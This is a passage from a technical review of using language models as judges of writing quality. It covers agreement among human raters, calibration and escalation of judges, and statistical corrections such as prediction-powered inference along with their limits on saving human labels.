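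Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each panel's ratings depended on which system had written the summary. The system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' ratings depended more on the article, which accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation, compared with about 6% expected by chance. Narayanan concludes that the crowdworkers consistently measured something, but not the differences between the systems the benchmark is meant to rank.

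It is unclear what the crowdworkers measured. Which article was being summarized explains only a small part of their agreement, and Narayanan found that their ratings had almost no relation to the length of the summaries or to the experts' overall impression. A data error could also produce this pattern. If the released file attached sets of crowd ratings to the wrong summaries of the same article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, but their ratings would have almost no relation to anyone else's. Narayanan counted the records and reproduced published figures for agreement among raters, but neither check would detect such an error. There is no direct evidence that it happened, but the result needs repeating on other data.

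The two panels also worked differently. The experts rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see each other's first scores. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. In the first round they had agreed less than the crowdworkers, whose alpha was 0.49. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a similar pattern in essay marking, where training and discussion raise agreement among markers who would not otherwise settle on one true score.

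The experiment covers one family of models, one prompt and one kind of text. A summary can be checked against its article, so crowdworkers and experts might differ more about fiction, or in other ways. Narayanan examined 13 collections of human ratings and found that only SummEval had both panels and the individual ratings needed for this comparison.

### How far readers agree about fiction

In 1982 the psychologist Teresa Amabile proposed defining a product as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The results of her consensual assessment technique therefore depend heavily on who the observers are.

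*Art or Artifice?* (2023) took this approach with short stories. Ten experts, including creative writing teachers, literary agents and trained writers, assessed 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models of the time. Three experts read each story and judged whether it passed each of 14 tests, such as whether the ending felt earned. Agreement on individual tests was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.41. The correlation between experts on the number of tests a story passed was 0.69.

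Some of this agreement comes from the large gap in quality. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the tests on average, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Experts agreed most (0.66) on whether a story had an original theme and whether it worked on several levels of meaning. These sound like two of the most subjective questions, but the models' stories nearly always failed them and the *New Yorker* stories usually passed. Experts agreed least (0.27) on coherence and on the balance between scene and summary, where some of the models' stories did fairly well. They would probably agree less about stories of similar quality, which are the ones a judge most often has to compare.

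Benchmark builders often keep only the questions on which people agree. *CreativityPrism* (2025) reused a set of 14 tests but kept only those with a kappa of at least 0.4, which at most six meet. The tests of coherence, pacing and character development all fall below that level. A judge's score on the tests that were kept is weak evidence of how it would handle the others.

Agreement is higher still when raters share detailed instructions. For *RAVEL* (2026), 36 people with writing expertise scored texts by language models, two per text, and their scores correlated at 0.87. In *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), pairs of computer science students used the judge's rubric to score poems, simple stories and creative solutions to problems, and their scores correlated at 0.70 to 0.78. These correlations show that people can apply the same criteria,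 but not that they would choose those criteria as readers.

Trained writers and general readers can have opposite preferences. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words written in the styles of 50 well-known authors, some by writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree and others by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In blind comparisons of writing quality, 28 MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human passages (odds ratio 0.13 for the AI text, where 1 means no preference), while 516 college-educated general readers preferred the AI passages (odds ratio 1.82). A judge that always picked the AI passage would agree with general readers slightly more often than not, and with trained writers rarely.

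The trained writers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. The general readers' low agreement could reflect carelessness or a wide range of tastes. Carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because they had a clear preference as a group. Showing them the same passages again would help to separate the two explanations, since careless readers would often contradict themselves.

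The difference between the groups also depends on the texts. When Chakrabarty and colleagues trained GPT-4o on each author's complete works, both groups preferred its passages to the human ones. In the statistical model the researchers fitted to these choices, trained writers had a 58% chance of picking the AI passage and general readers had a 70% chance.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for the criteria behind such differences. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and described each story with 17 measurable features, including sentence length, vocabulary and changes in emotional tone. They trained a model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader preferred, then sorted the readers into two groups by the features that mattered most in those models. Choices in the first group, mostly general readers, depended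 on sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. Choices in the second, mostly critics and professional writers, depended more on variety of themes, rhythm and emotional tone.

The method found these groups without information about the readers' expertise. But general readers and critics rated different stories in different datasets, so differences between the stories may explain some of the contrast. A stronger test would give both kinds of reader the same stories, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon did.

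A judge trained on one group's preferences can fail to predict another's. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained reward models on paragraphs that professional writers had edited, treating the edited version as the better one. Their best model picked the preferred text in 67% to 99.8% of pairs on four datasets with expert labels, but in only 51% of pairs from a public chat arena. The arena votes may also be noisy, since no system they tested reached 60% on those pairs. That noise can't be measured because each pair has only one vote.

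### How far people agree about helpfulness

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* describes how Zheng and colleagues popularized judge models in 2023, reporting that GPT-4 agreed with people about chatbot answers almost as often as people agreed with each other. This comparison became a common argument for replacing human raters. It shows that the judge agreed with people about as often as a typical person did on those answers, but not that it disagreed with them on the same answers where people disagreed with each other, or for the same reasons.

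*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets to find out why annotators preferred different chat answers. Some disagreed about format, such as how to organise the answer. On some requests, the preference depended on personal taste. Annotators also often disagreed about whether the assistant should have refused and, when both answers were refusals, about which was better. Few of these disagreements look like carelessness. The paper also notes that the public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the answers on which annotators disagreed most.

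Choosing raters from a single country does not remove differences in values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to everyday requests, three of which were selected to express different values. In one example, a user is struggling with a loss, and some people would want an answer that affirms their faith while others would want a secular one. In all five countries, many people leaned towards traditional values and many towards secular ones. The survey was designed to bring out such differences, so ordinary pairs of answers would divide people less.

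Raters can also agree on ordinary pairs of answers even though their preferences differ. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 language models, answering the same requests in English, nearly always expressed secular and individualist values, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. If both answers in a pair are secular, a religious reader and a secular one may well choose the same answer because it is clearer. Their agreement would not show how they would choose if one answer mentioned faith.

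Not every difference between people leads to different ratings. *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025) found that location, language and experience had no significant effect on whether people preferred answers that a safety system had revised. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people chose a course of action in each of many everyday scenarios, and demographic groups were about equally likely to pick the action that expressed a given trait. However, most participants lived in the United States or Britain. The groups could also have disagreed about particular scenarios, because two groups can each choose the bolder action half the time but in different scenarios.

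### When more than one rating is reasonable

A single reader can also find two ratings equally reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when a task leaves out context or defines a quality loosely. If a form asks whether a story is original, a reader who finds the plot stale and the language fresh could defend either answer but must pick one.

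This can make a judge and a panel with identical views appear to disagree. Suppose 40% of readers think only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think only "no" is, and 30% would accept both. If the readers who would accept both split evenly, 55% of the panel will answer "yes". A judge with the same distribution of views that always answers "no" when it would accept both will answer "yes" 40% of the time. The panel's majority label will then be "yes" and the judge's will be "no".

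Guerdan and colleagues prove that it's impossible to tell from such forced choices how many people would accept both options, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when undecided. Many different sets of views would produce the same answers. The researchers therefore recommend adding a defined "maybe" or "tie" option, or letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

An earlier version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as fluency, relevance and toxicity, to test whether making people pick a single option changes which judge looks best. In one toxicity comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when judges were measured against these forced choices. When they were measured by how often they would allow or block the same comments as people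 who could mark both options, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude did 30% worse. The final version, which tested nine models, found that choosing a judge by forced choices can reduce performance by up to 31%.

These figures depend on assumptions about people, because the original datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues asked the models for both kinds of rating, but for the human raters they simulated a range of possible views. They showed that rankings can change under plausible assumptions, but did not measure how often this happens. In the simulations, about 100 items with both kinds of human rating were enough to choose a judge almost as well as a full set. That would be a small addition to a study of fiction, where readers are probably undecided more often than they are about fluency.

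### Finding the cause of a low score

A low correlation with people can mean that the judge is weak, that the panel is noisy or that the panel has a different idea of quality. The first step in telling these apart is to calculate the highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach given the noise in the panel's ratings. In *Measuring LLM Novelty*, the two students' scores for simple stories correlated at 0.73, so a judge's correlation with their average could reach about 0.92. The judge, a version of GPT-4o, reached only 0.53. Noise in the students' ratings explains little of the gap between 0.53 and a perfect correlation, though the paper presents the result as support for using the judge.

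Part of a judge's shortfall may come from noise in its own scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that judge models often give the same text different scores on different runs. If a judge's scores have reliability R_J, its highest expected correlation falls to √(R_J × R_k). Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but a judge that gives the same wrong scores every time needs better training or a better model.

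More raters help when the panel is noisy. For choices between two options, kappa is roughly the reliability of a single rating, so the figures from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon suggest that reaching a ceiling of 0.9 would take about six trained writers or about 49 general readers. Adding general readers would make their average steadier, but if they disagree because of taste, that average may describe few of them.

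When two reliable panels disagree, as the experts and crowdworkers did in SummEval, adding raters doesn't resolve the disagreement. More crowdworkers would only have given a more precise estimate of the crowdworkers' view. The developer has to decide whose ratings the judge should predict, recruit raters from that group and give the judge the same instructions as the raters. A literary magazine might choose trained writers, while a storytelling app might choose its users or accept upvotes, as LitBench does.

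Checking for this requires every person's ratings and a record of which panel each person belongs to. Some datasets, such as HelpSteer3, keep only the most similar ratings. The ceiling calculated from such a dataset is too high, so some of the disagreement among people is counted as the judge's error.

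## Correcting a judge with a sample of human ratings

A developer can use a human panel's ratings to correct a judge as well as to test it. The panel and the judge rate the same few hundred answers, and the developer works out a correction from the differences. The correction moves the judge's scores towards that particular panel's ratings. How much it helps depends on the kind of error the judge makes.

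### Errors of level, spread, confidence and ranking

Suppose people rate five stories from 1 to 10, and three judges score the same stories.

| Story | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 7.0 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 7.4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 7.6 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 9 | 8.0 | 2 |
| E | 8 | 10 | 8.2 | 5 |

Judge 1 makes an error of level, which can be corrected by subtracting 2 from its scores. Judge 2 makes an error of spread, because its scores fall in too narrow a range. Multiplying them by 5 and then subtracting 33 gives exactly the ratings people gave. Judge 3 uses the same five numbers as people but gives them to the wrong stories. Its average and spread match people's, but its rank correlation with them is −0.3, and no correction that keeps its scores in the same order can change that.

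A judge's confidence can also be wrong. If it reports 90% confidence on a group of pairs but picks the answer people prefer in only 75% of them, a developer can relabel its 90% as 75% without changing the judge's choices.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of remapping scores. The one they recommend adapts a method from educational testing called quantile matching:

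corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of the judge's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human rating at the same position in the human distribution. If 30% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower, a 4 becomes the 30th percentile of the human ratings.

The tests covered four judges, including one with 20 billion parameters and one with 2.8 trillion, and five datasets of chat answers, summaries and other tasks. Fourteen of the 17 methods brought the scores significantly closer to human ratings on items not used for fitting. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Most of the methods cannot change the order of the answers, and those that can did not improve the correlation either.

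Remapping also narrowed the gap in error between the smaller and larger judges. Part of a larger judge's advantage on such measures therefore comes from using the scale more as people do, and a sample of human ratings can correct a smaller judge's scores for this difference. However, none of the four judges was small in the sense used here, and none of the datasets was devoted to fiction.

A fall in average error can be misleading, because a method can achieve it by moving every score towards the human average, which shrinks the differences between answers. Subasic and colleagues therefore also measured how far the distribution of corrected scores was from the distribution of human scores.

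Remapping can't separate answers that received the same score, either. When a judge gives every AI story a 5 for creativity, as Llama 3.3 did, any correction will give them all the same new score. A finer scale sometimes helps. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, general models scored 16 answers to each problem. On a scale from 1 to 6, an average of 10 to 15 answers shared the top score. On a scale from 1 to 100, only two to four did, and the judges separated correct from incorrect answers in 72% to 91% of pairs, up from 51% to 68%. Those problems had checkable answers, and it is unclear whether a coarse scale also hides distinctions that a judge of fiction could make.

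A correction can improve the ranking if it uses information besides the score. In an example from *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a Llama judge compared pairs of items to find the best ones. With 120 comparisons, the usual method recovered half of the top items. A model that corrected for the judge's preference for one answer position recovered 61%, and 82% when it was also used to choose which items to compare next. Choosing the comparisons this way without correcting for position raised recovery by only one percentage point.

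### Judges that repeat themselves

Repeating a judgement tests a judge's consistency without human ratings, but a judge can give the same wrong score every time. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small judges score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion did so on 92.3%. Their scores' correlations with the average rating of nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

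The Llama judge scored 23 points too high on average and the Qwen judge 10 points too high. Subtracting those amounts would remove the average bias but would not change either correlation. Averaging more runs would hardly help, because the runs are nearly identical.

Both judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. On writing, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.13. These low correlations fit the idea that small judges struggle with subjective tasks, but the Llama judge did even worse on mathematics (0.03), where the Qwen judge reached 0.51. Each category had only 60 answers, so the true correlation for writing could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.4.

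The answers also came from an instruction-tuned GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Half of them were 77 characters or shorter, so the writing task had little in common with judging a story. The nine raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, much higher than is usual for ratings of writing. Perhaps many answers were plainly good or bad, which would make the judges' low correlations more surprising. The study shows that a judge can be consistent without agreeing with human raters, but its correlations are poor estimates of how these judges would do on fluent text.

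### Confidence and size

The argument for size holds that calibration improves with scale. For confidence, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of stories. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and picks the preferred story in 45, which is 75%. It reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and picks the preferred story in 22, which is 55%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

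Relabelling the two confidence levels as 75% and 55% would bring the calibration error on these pairs to zero, but the judge would still be right 67 times out of 100. A judge that reported 67% on every pair would also have a calibration error of zero, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which verdicts to check.

The belief that larger models are better calibrated goes back to work such as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. They tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and the larger models' probabilities matched their accuracy more closely. Those questions had correct answers, and the models answered them rather than judging other models' writing.

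Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a similar trend among judges. They asked 14 models to pick the correct answer in 350 hard pairs from JudgeBench and to state their confidence. Most were overconfident. The calibration error was 0.26 for GPT-4.1, 0.33 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and 0.57 for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the three.

Much of this trend reflects accuracy. GPT-4.1-nano was right on only 27% of pairs, far below guessing, probably because the benchmark gives no credit for a verdict that changes when the answers swap places. A judge choosing between two answers should rarely report less than 50% confidence in its choice, so at least 0.23 of nano's calibration error follows from its low accuracy. Judges of similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4 was right about as often as GPT-4.1 (64% against 63%), but its calibration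 error was 0.18.

Newer results show no steady relation with model size. *To Jev or Not to Jev*, by Subramanian, tested general models and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing text. The table compares smaller and larger models from five families. The error figures combine results from several sets of pairs, most of which have checkable answers.

| Family | Smaller model | Calibration error | Larger model | Calibration error |
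|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 4 billion | 0.058 | 9 billion | 0.098 |
| pplx-decider | 4.5 billion | 0.041 | 27 billion | 0.038 |
| Clef | 9 billion | 0.093 | 27 billion | 0.132 |
| DReX | 9 billion | 0.112 | 27 billion | 0.024 |
| Claude | Haiku 5.5, size unpublished | 0.056 | Opus 5.5, size unpublished | 0.087 |

Size alone is a poor guide to how far a judge's confidence can be trusted. The larger model is clearly better calibrated only in the DReX family, and is worse in three of the others. The comparison doesn't isolate size, because models in a family can also differ in training, and Opus reasoned before answering while Haiku did not.

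Training has a clearer effect. Kev-4B started as Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a pretrained model with a calibration error of 0.204, and training it to make decisions cut the error to 0.058. Its published training data includes classification tasks, policy rules and consumer complaints but no human preferences between answers, so its calibration improved without a sample of human ratings. Accuracy didn't always improve with calibration. Training raised accuracy by 22 points on LLMBar, but accuracy fell from 60.7% to 57.3% on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers.

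*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained simple classifiers on judges' internal activations to estimate how likely each verdict was to be right. These estimates were better calibrated than both the judges' stated confidence and the share of repeated runs that gave the same verdict, and they used about a tenth of the computation.

Low calibration error does not guarantee that a judge agrees with people on subjective qualities. Jev, a commercial decision model, had the lowest calibration error in Subramanian's study (0.019), but its scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. The 27-billion-parameter pplx-decider had twice the calibration error and a higher correlation, 0.50. The four general judges, from Haiku to Opus with reasoning, had correlations between 0.43 and 0.44.

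### Sending uncertain items to a stronger judge

Developers can use a judge's confidence to decide which items to escalate. A small judge assesses every item and passes those below a confidence threshold to a stronger judge or a person. This works only if the small judge is less confident when it is wrong. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In the example with 100 pairs of stories, the value is 0.61, and relabelling the confidence levels doesn't change it.

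Subramanian used Opus 5.5 as the stronger judge. He set each threshold on 30% of the prompts, choosing the lowest one that kept accuracy within a point of Opus's, and tested it on the rest. With Kev-4B as the first judge, accuracy on LLMBar came within a point of Opus's, but 80% of the items had to go to Opus. Kev-4B's confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with a score of 0.63 to 0.81, depending on the benchmark.

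Stronger first judges escalated far fewer items. Pplx-decider matched Opus's 91.7% on LLMBar while escalating 17% of items to it, at about a fifth of the cost of using Opus for everything. Jev reached 90.7% while escalating 10%. On JudgeBench, which was harder, Jev escalated 60% of items and still scored two points below Opus.

The threshold may not work on new items. On RewardBench 2, the 78 prompts used to set it happened to be easier than the others. Kev-4B therefore escalated only 16% of the test items and finished 17 points below Opus, while Jev escalated none. Subramanian concludes that setting a threshold requires a few hundred labelled items from the task itself.

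Escalation also assumes that the second judge is better than the first. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chat answers, Kev-4B agreed with people on 83.0% of pairs and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on 83.5%, so the best policy was never to escalate. Haiku and Opus have similar correlations with helpfulness ratings, so escalating from Haiku to Opus isn't advisable either. For subjective tasks, a member of the human panel is a more sensible second judge than a larger model. But people will see only the items on which the first judge has low confidence, so they won't see stories that it confidently rewards for ornate prose.

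### SLMEval

A developer can also use a few human preferences to find out which systems a judge overrates. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) argue in *SLMEval* that researchers had tested calibrated judges mainly on narrow, well-structured benchmarks. They found that these judges' scores often correlated weakly, or even negatively, with human judgments on open-ended tasks from real products.

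Their method, SLMEval, starts with a small number of human preferences between the answers of competing systems. It treats the quality of the systems as a set of weights that add up to 1 and looks for weights that fit the preferences. Many sets of weights will fit, so it chooses the one with the highest entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the weight of system i. Entropy is highest when all the weights are equal, so maximizing it keeps them as even as the human preferences allow. Finally, the method uses the weights to adjust the judge's scores.

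In an example with three systems, A, B and C, each gets a weight of 1/3 when there are no human preferences. Suppose people's choices then imply that A deserves twice the weight of B, and nobody has compared C with anything. Maximizing entropy under that condition gives A a weight of 0.44, B 0.22 and C 0.35, which leaves C close to its starting weight.

On one product task, SLMEval had a rank correlation of 0.57 with human judgments. The correlation was negative for G-Eval, a widely used method in which GPT-4 scores texts against written criteria. Daynauth and colleagues also report strong correlations for SLMEval on a second product task and a public benchmark, at between a fifth and a thirtieth of the cost of calibrated judges that use GPT-4.

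SLMEval can change a ranking because its weights add information about which system wrote each answer. Some of the improvement therefore comes from people's preferences between systems and doesn't show that the judge recognizes good writing any better. A weight for each system also can't help choose between two stories by the same system. For a new system, the method has little data for setting a weight until people have compared some of its answers.

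### Prediction-powered inference

Developers often need only a system's overall win rate, so they don't have to correct each verdict. Collecting more verdicts from the judge reduces random error but not bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 23 pairs of systems where people clearly preferred one system. With 25 verdicts, Haiku 4.5 reliably picked the preferred system in 22 pairs. At every sample size tested, the larger Sonnet failed to do so in six pairs and Opus in eight.

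Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and then removes it:

estimate = judge's average on the large set + (people's average − judge's average on the rated set)

Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 10,000 items and prefers A on 70% of them. The judge and human raters then both compare the systems on another 200 items, where the judge prefers A on 68% and the humans prefer A on 58%. The judge favours A by 10 points more than the humans do, so subtracting 10 points from the original 70% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

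The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and people disagree. Here they disagree on 30% of the 200 items.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 96 | 20 |
| People prefer B | 40 | 44 |

The variance of the estimate has one part from each set of items:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(judge − people) / n

With N = 10,000 and n = 200, this is 0.21/10,000 + 0.29/200, or about 0.00147. The standard error is the square root, about 0.038. The 200 human labels alone give a variance of 0.58 × 0.42/200, or about 0.00122, and a standard error of 0.035, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts has made the estimate less precise. With the same bias, the judge would have to disagree with people on fewer than about 25% of items for the plain correction to be more precise than the human labels alone.

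A tuned version avoids this loss by mixing the two estimates:

tuned estimate = λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × human estimate

The best λ depends on the covariance between the judge's and people's choices. In this case it is about 0.39, which gives an estimate of 58.8% with a standard error of about 0.032. The reduction in variance compared with human labels alone is

reduction = ρ² / (1 + n/N)

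where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and people's choices. Here ρ is 0.37, so the reduction is about 14%. The 10,000 verdicts are worth about 31 more human labels.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, for two-way choices and random samples, no other unbiased method that uses only these labels can do better. Each human label can become at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times as valuable, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

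Pairwise accuracy can be converted into this factor if each answer is preferred half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions. In that case, ρ and kappa both equal twice the accuracy minus one. The table applies this formula to accuracies like those reported for judges of fiction and chat.

| Agreement with people | Example | 100 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Qwen2.5-7B on LitBench | 104 |
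| 68% | GPT-5.2 on chat votes | 116 |
| 73% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on LitBench | 127 |
| 78% | Trained reward models on LitBench | 146 |
| 85% | None of the judges tested on fiction | 196 |

*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences between chatbots. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, so that the analysis can filter out the less useful verdicts.

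*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4. In its simulations, a judge at that level makes a sample of human ratings as informative as one about 1.5 times as large. On balanced pairs, a judge needs to be about 82% accurate to reach that level. Most judges of creative writing fall well short, so under this method they can supplement human ratings but replace few of them.

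### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues also prove a limit for judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. If b is the share of the model's answers that are good and AG is how often the judge agrees with the true label, then

if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

The factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is then at most 2. Even with unlimited verdicts, such a judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

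Suppose a model answers 90% of questions well and the judge is wrong on 10% of its verdicts, so the judge's errors are as common as the bad answers it's supposed to find. In the most helpful case, the judge catches every bad answer and all its mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 20% of the answers, and half of the flags are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is 0.44, so each human label counts for as much as 1.8 labels would without the judge.

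The theorem assumes that scores have two values, such as good and bad, that people label a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased and doesn't use the content of the prompts. The comparison between AG and b also assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Dorner and colleagues extend the bound on prediction-powered inference to judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts. They also show that a judge that makes a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes can raise the value of labels by a factor of up to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise it by a factor of up to 4.

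In preference comparisons, b is a system's win rate, and the theorem's condition is often not met. In the example with systems A and B, people prefer A 58% of the time and the judge agrees with people 70% of the time, so AG is greater than b and the theorem does not apply. The saving is still small because the judge's correlation with people is low. For fiction and chat, that correlation is therefore a better guide to the savings than whether the judge is stronger than the system it evaluates.

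In tests on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, it approached 2 for some systems but never reached it. Using probabilities instead of verdicts raised it slightly above 2 for one more model, Llama 3 70B. The judges were leading models in 2024, and a current model could do better on MMLU because it would make fewer mistakes. Improvement is less likely on preference judgments, since newer judges still disagree with people on many pairs.

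Even a judge with high agreement can rank systems in the wrong order if its verdicts aren't corrected. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a system's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, each score can be off by 15 points, so the order of two systems is guaranteed to be right only if they differ by more than 30 points. This is a worst case, but competing systems often differ by only a few points.

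Several later methods relax the theorem's assumptions. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes that a judge score every item and people rate a subsample, with more ratings for the kinds of item whose human ratings the judge predicts poorly. The analysis has to correct for this uneven sampling, because the extra ratings of difficult items would otherwise exaggerate the judge's overall error. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the correction to rankings in which earlier votes determine which systems people compare next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers.

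Such designs can save labels, but probably not most of them. Dorner and colleagues tested dividing items into groups before correcting them, and when evaluating the best models, this rarely more than doubled the effective number of labels. They see more promise in tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, and in tasks with enough data to train a specialized judge. The reward models trained on LitBench are specialized judges of this kind, but at 78% agreement they would make 100 labels only as informative as about 146.

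### How many ratings are needed, and when they expire

The number of human ratings needed depends on what the developer wants to correct. If a judge's grades are consistently too high or too low, very few ratings can be enough. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) used human labels to correct automatic judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen labels per topic removed most of the bias towards high grades and raised agreement (alpha) by between 0.10 and 0.17. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling three passages that a search engine had ranked at the top made almost no difference, so a developer should choose examples from across the grading scale. Fiction would probably need more labels, because literary quality is harder to define than relevance.

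A win rate needs hundreds or thousands. For a margin of error of m at 95% confidence, the number of human labels is roughly

n = 3.84 × p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ²) / m²

where p is the win rate. For two closely matched systems, a margin of 5 points takes about 384 labels without a judge, 332 with a judge like the one in the worked example, and 230 with one that reaches a ρ² of 0.4. A margin of 2 points takes 2,401 labels without a judge and 2,077 with the judge from the example. Correcting several judges together takes more labels, because *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) warns that an extra judge helps only if the labels are sufficient to learn how to use it.

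When estimating a win rate with a fixed number of ratings, it is better to spread them over many pairs. Six hundred pairs with one rating each give a more precise estimate than 200 pairs with three each, because additional ratings of the same pair reduce only the error caused by disagreement between raters. Testing whether a judge ranks individual stories correctly requires more ratings per story, because a single rating is a poor guide to the whole panel's opinion of it.

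A correction can become wrong when a system improves, even if the judge hasn't changed. In the worked example, the judge picks A in 83% of the pairs where people prefer A, and in 48% of those where people prefer B. Suppose A improves until people prefer it 80% of the time, while these two rates stay the same. The judge will then prefer A on about 76% of items, so it now understates A's win rate instead of overstating it. Subtracting the old bias of 10 points lowers the estimate to 66%, which is 14 points too low.

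Another method corrects for the two rates instead of the overall bias. If h is how often the judge picks A when people do, and f is how often it picks A when people prefer B, then

people's share for A = (judge's share for A − f) / (h − f)

This gives the correct 80% for the improved system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction from these rates and shows it is more precise than human labels alone only for some combinations of judge and win rate. Dividing by h − f, which is 0.35 here, almost triples any error. In the original example, this method puts A's share at 64% instead of 60% because it magnifies the two-point difference between the judge's results on the two sets of items.

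The two rates also have to stay the same from one system to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that developers can share a correction between systems only under that condition, and that prediction-powered inference generally needs human labels for each system. The condition is doubtful for fiction. If a judge rewards elaborate prose and a new system writes more elaborately, the judge will choose its writing more often even when people don't. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* that standard tests of fine-tuned judges neglect whether a judge stays accurate on newer systems' writing.

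A change of task can make the existing ratings irrelevant. People's ratings of fantasy stories for originality are weak evidence of how they would rate the kindness of advice, or even the originality of fantasy stories written for children. The developer needs to collect new ratings and check again that the panel represents the intended readers.

When only the judge changes, the old human ratings remain valid because the answers and the raters are the same. The developer can run the new judge on those answers and calculate a new correction without collecting more ratings. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so the developer may not know when a new correction is needed. Running the judge on a fixed set of rated answers at regular intervals would reveal such a change. A small judge on the developer's own computer changes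 only when the developer replaces it.

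## Training small judges on human preferences

Remapping a judge's scores usually doesn't change how it ranks the answers, so it can't help a judge that ranks worse stories above better ones. Training can change the ranking because it changes the weights the model uses to compute scores. Training needs more human labels than remapping does, and the judge learns the preferences of the people who supplied them.

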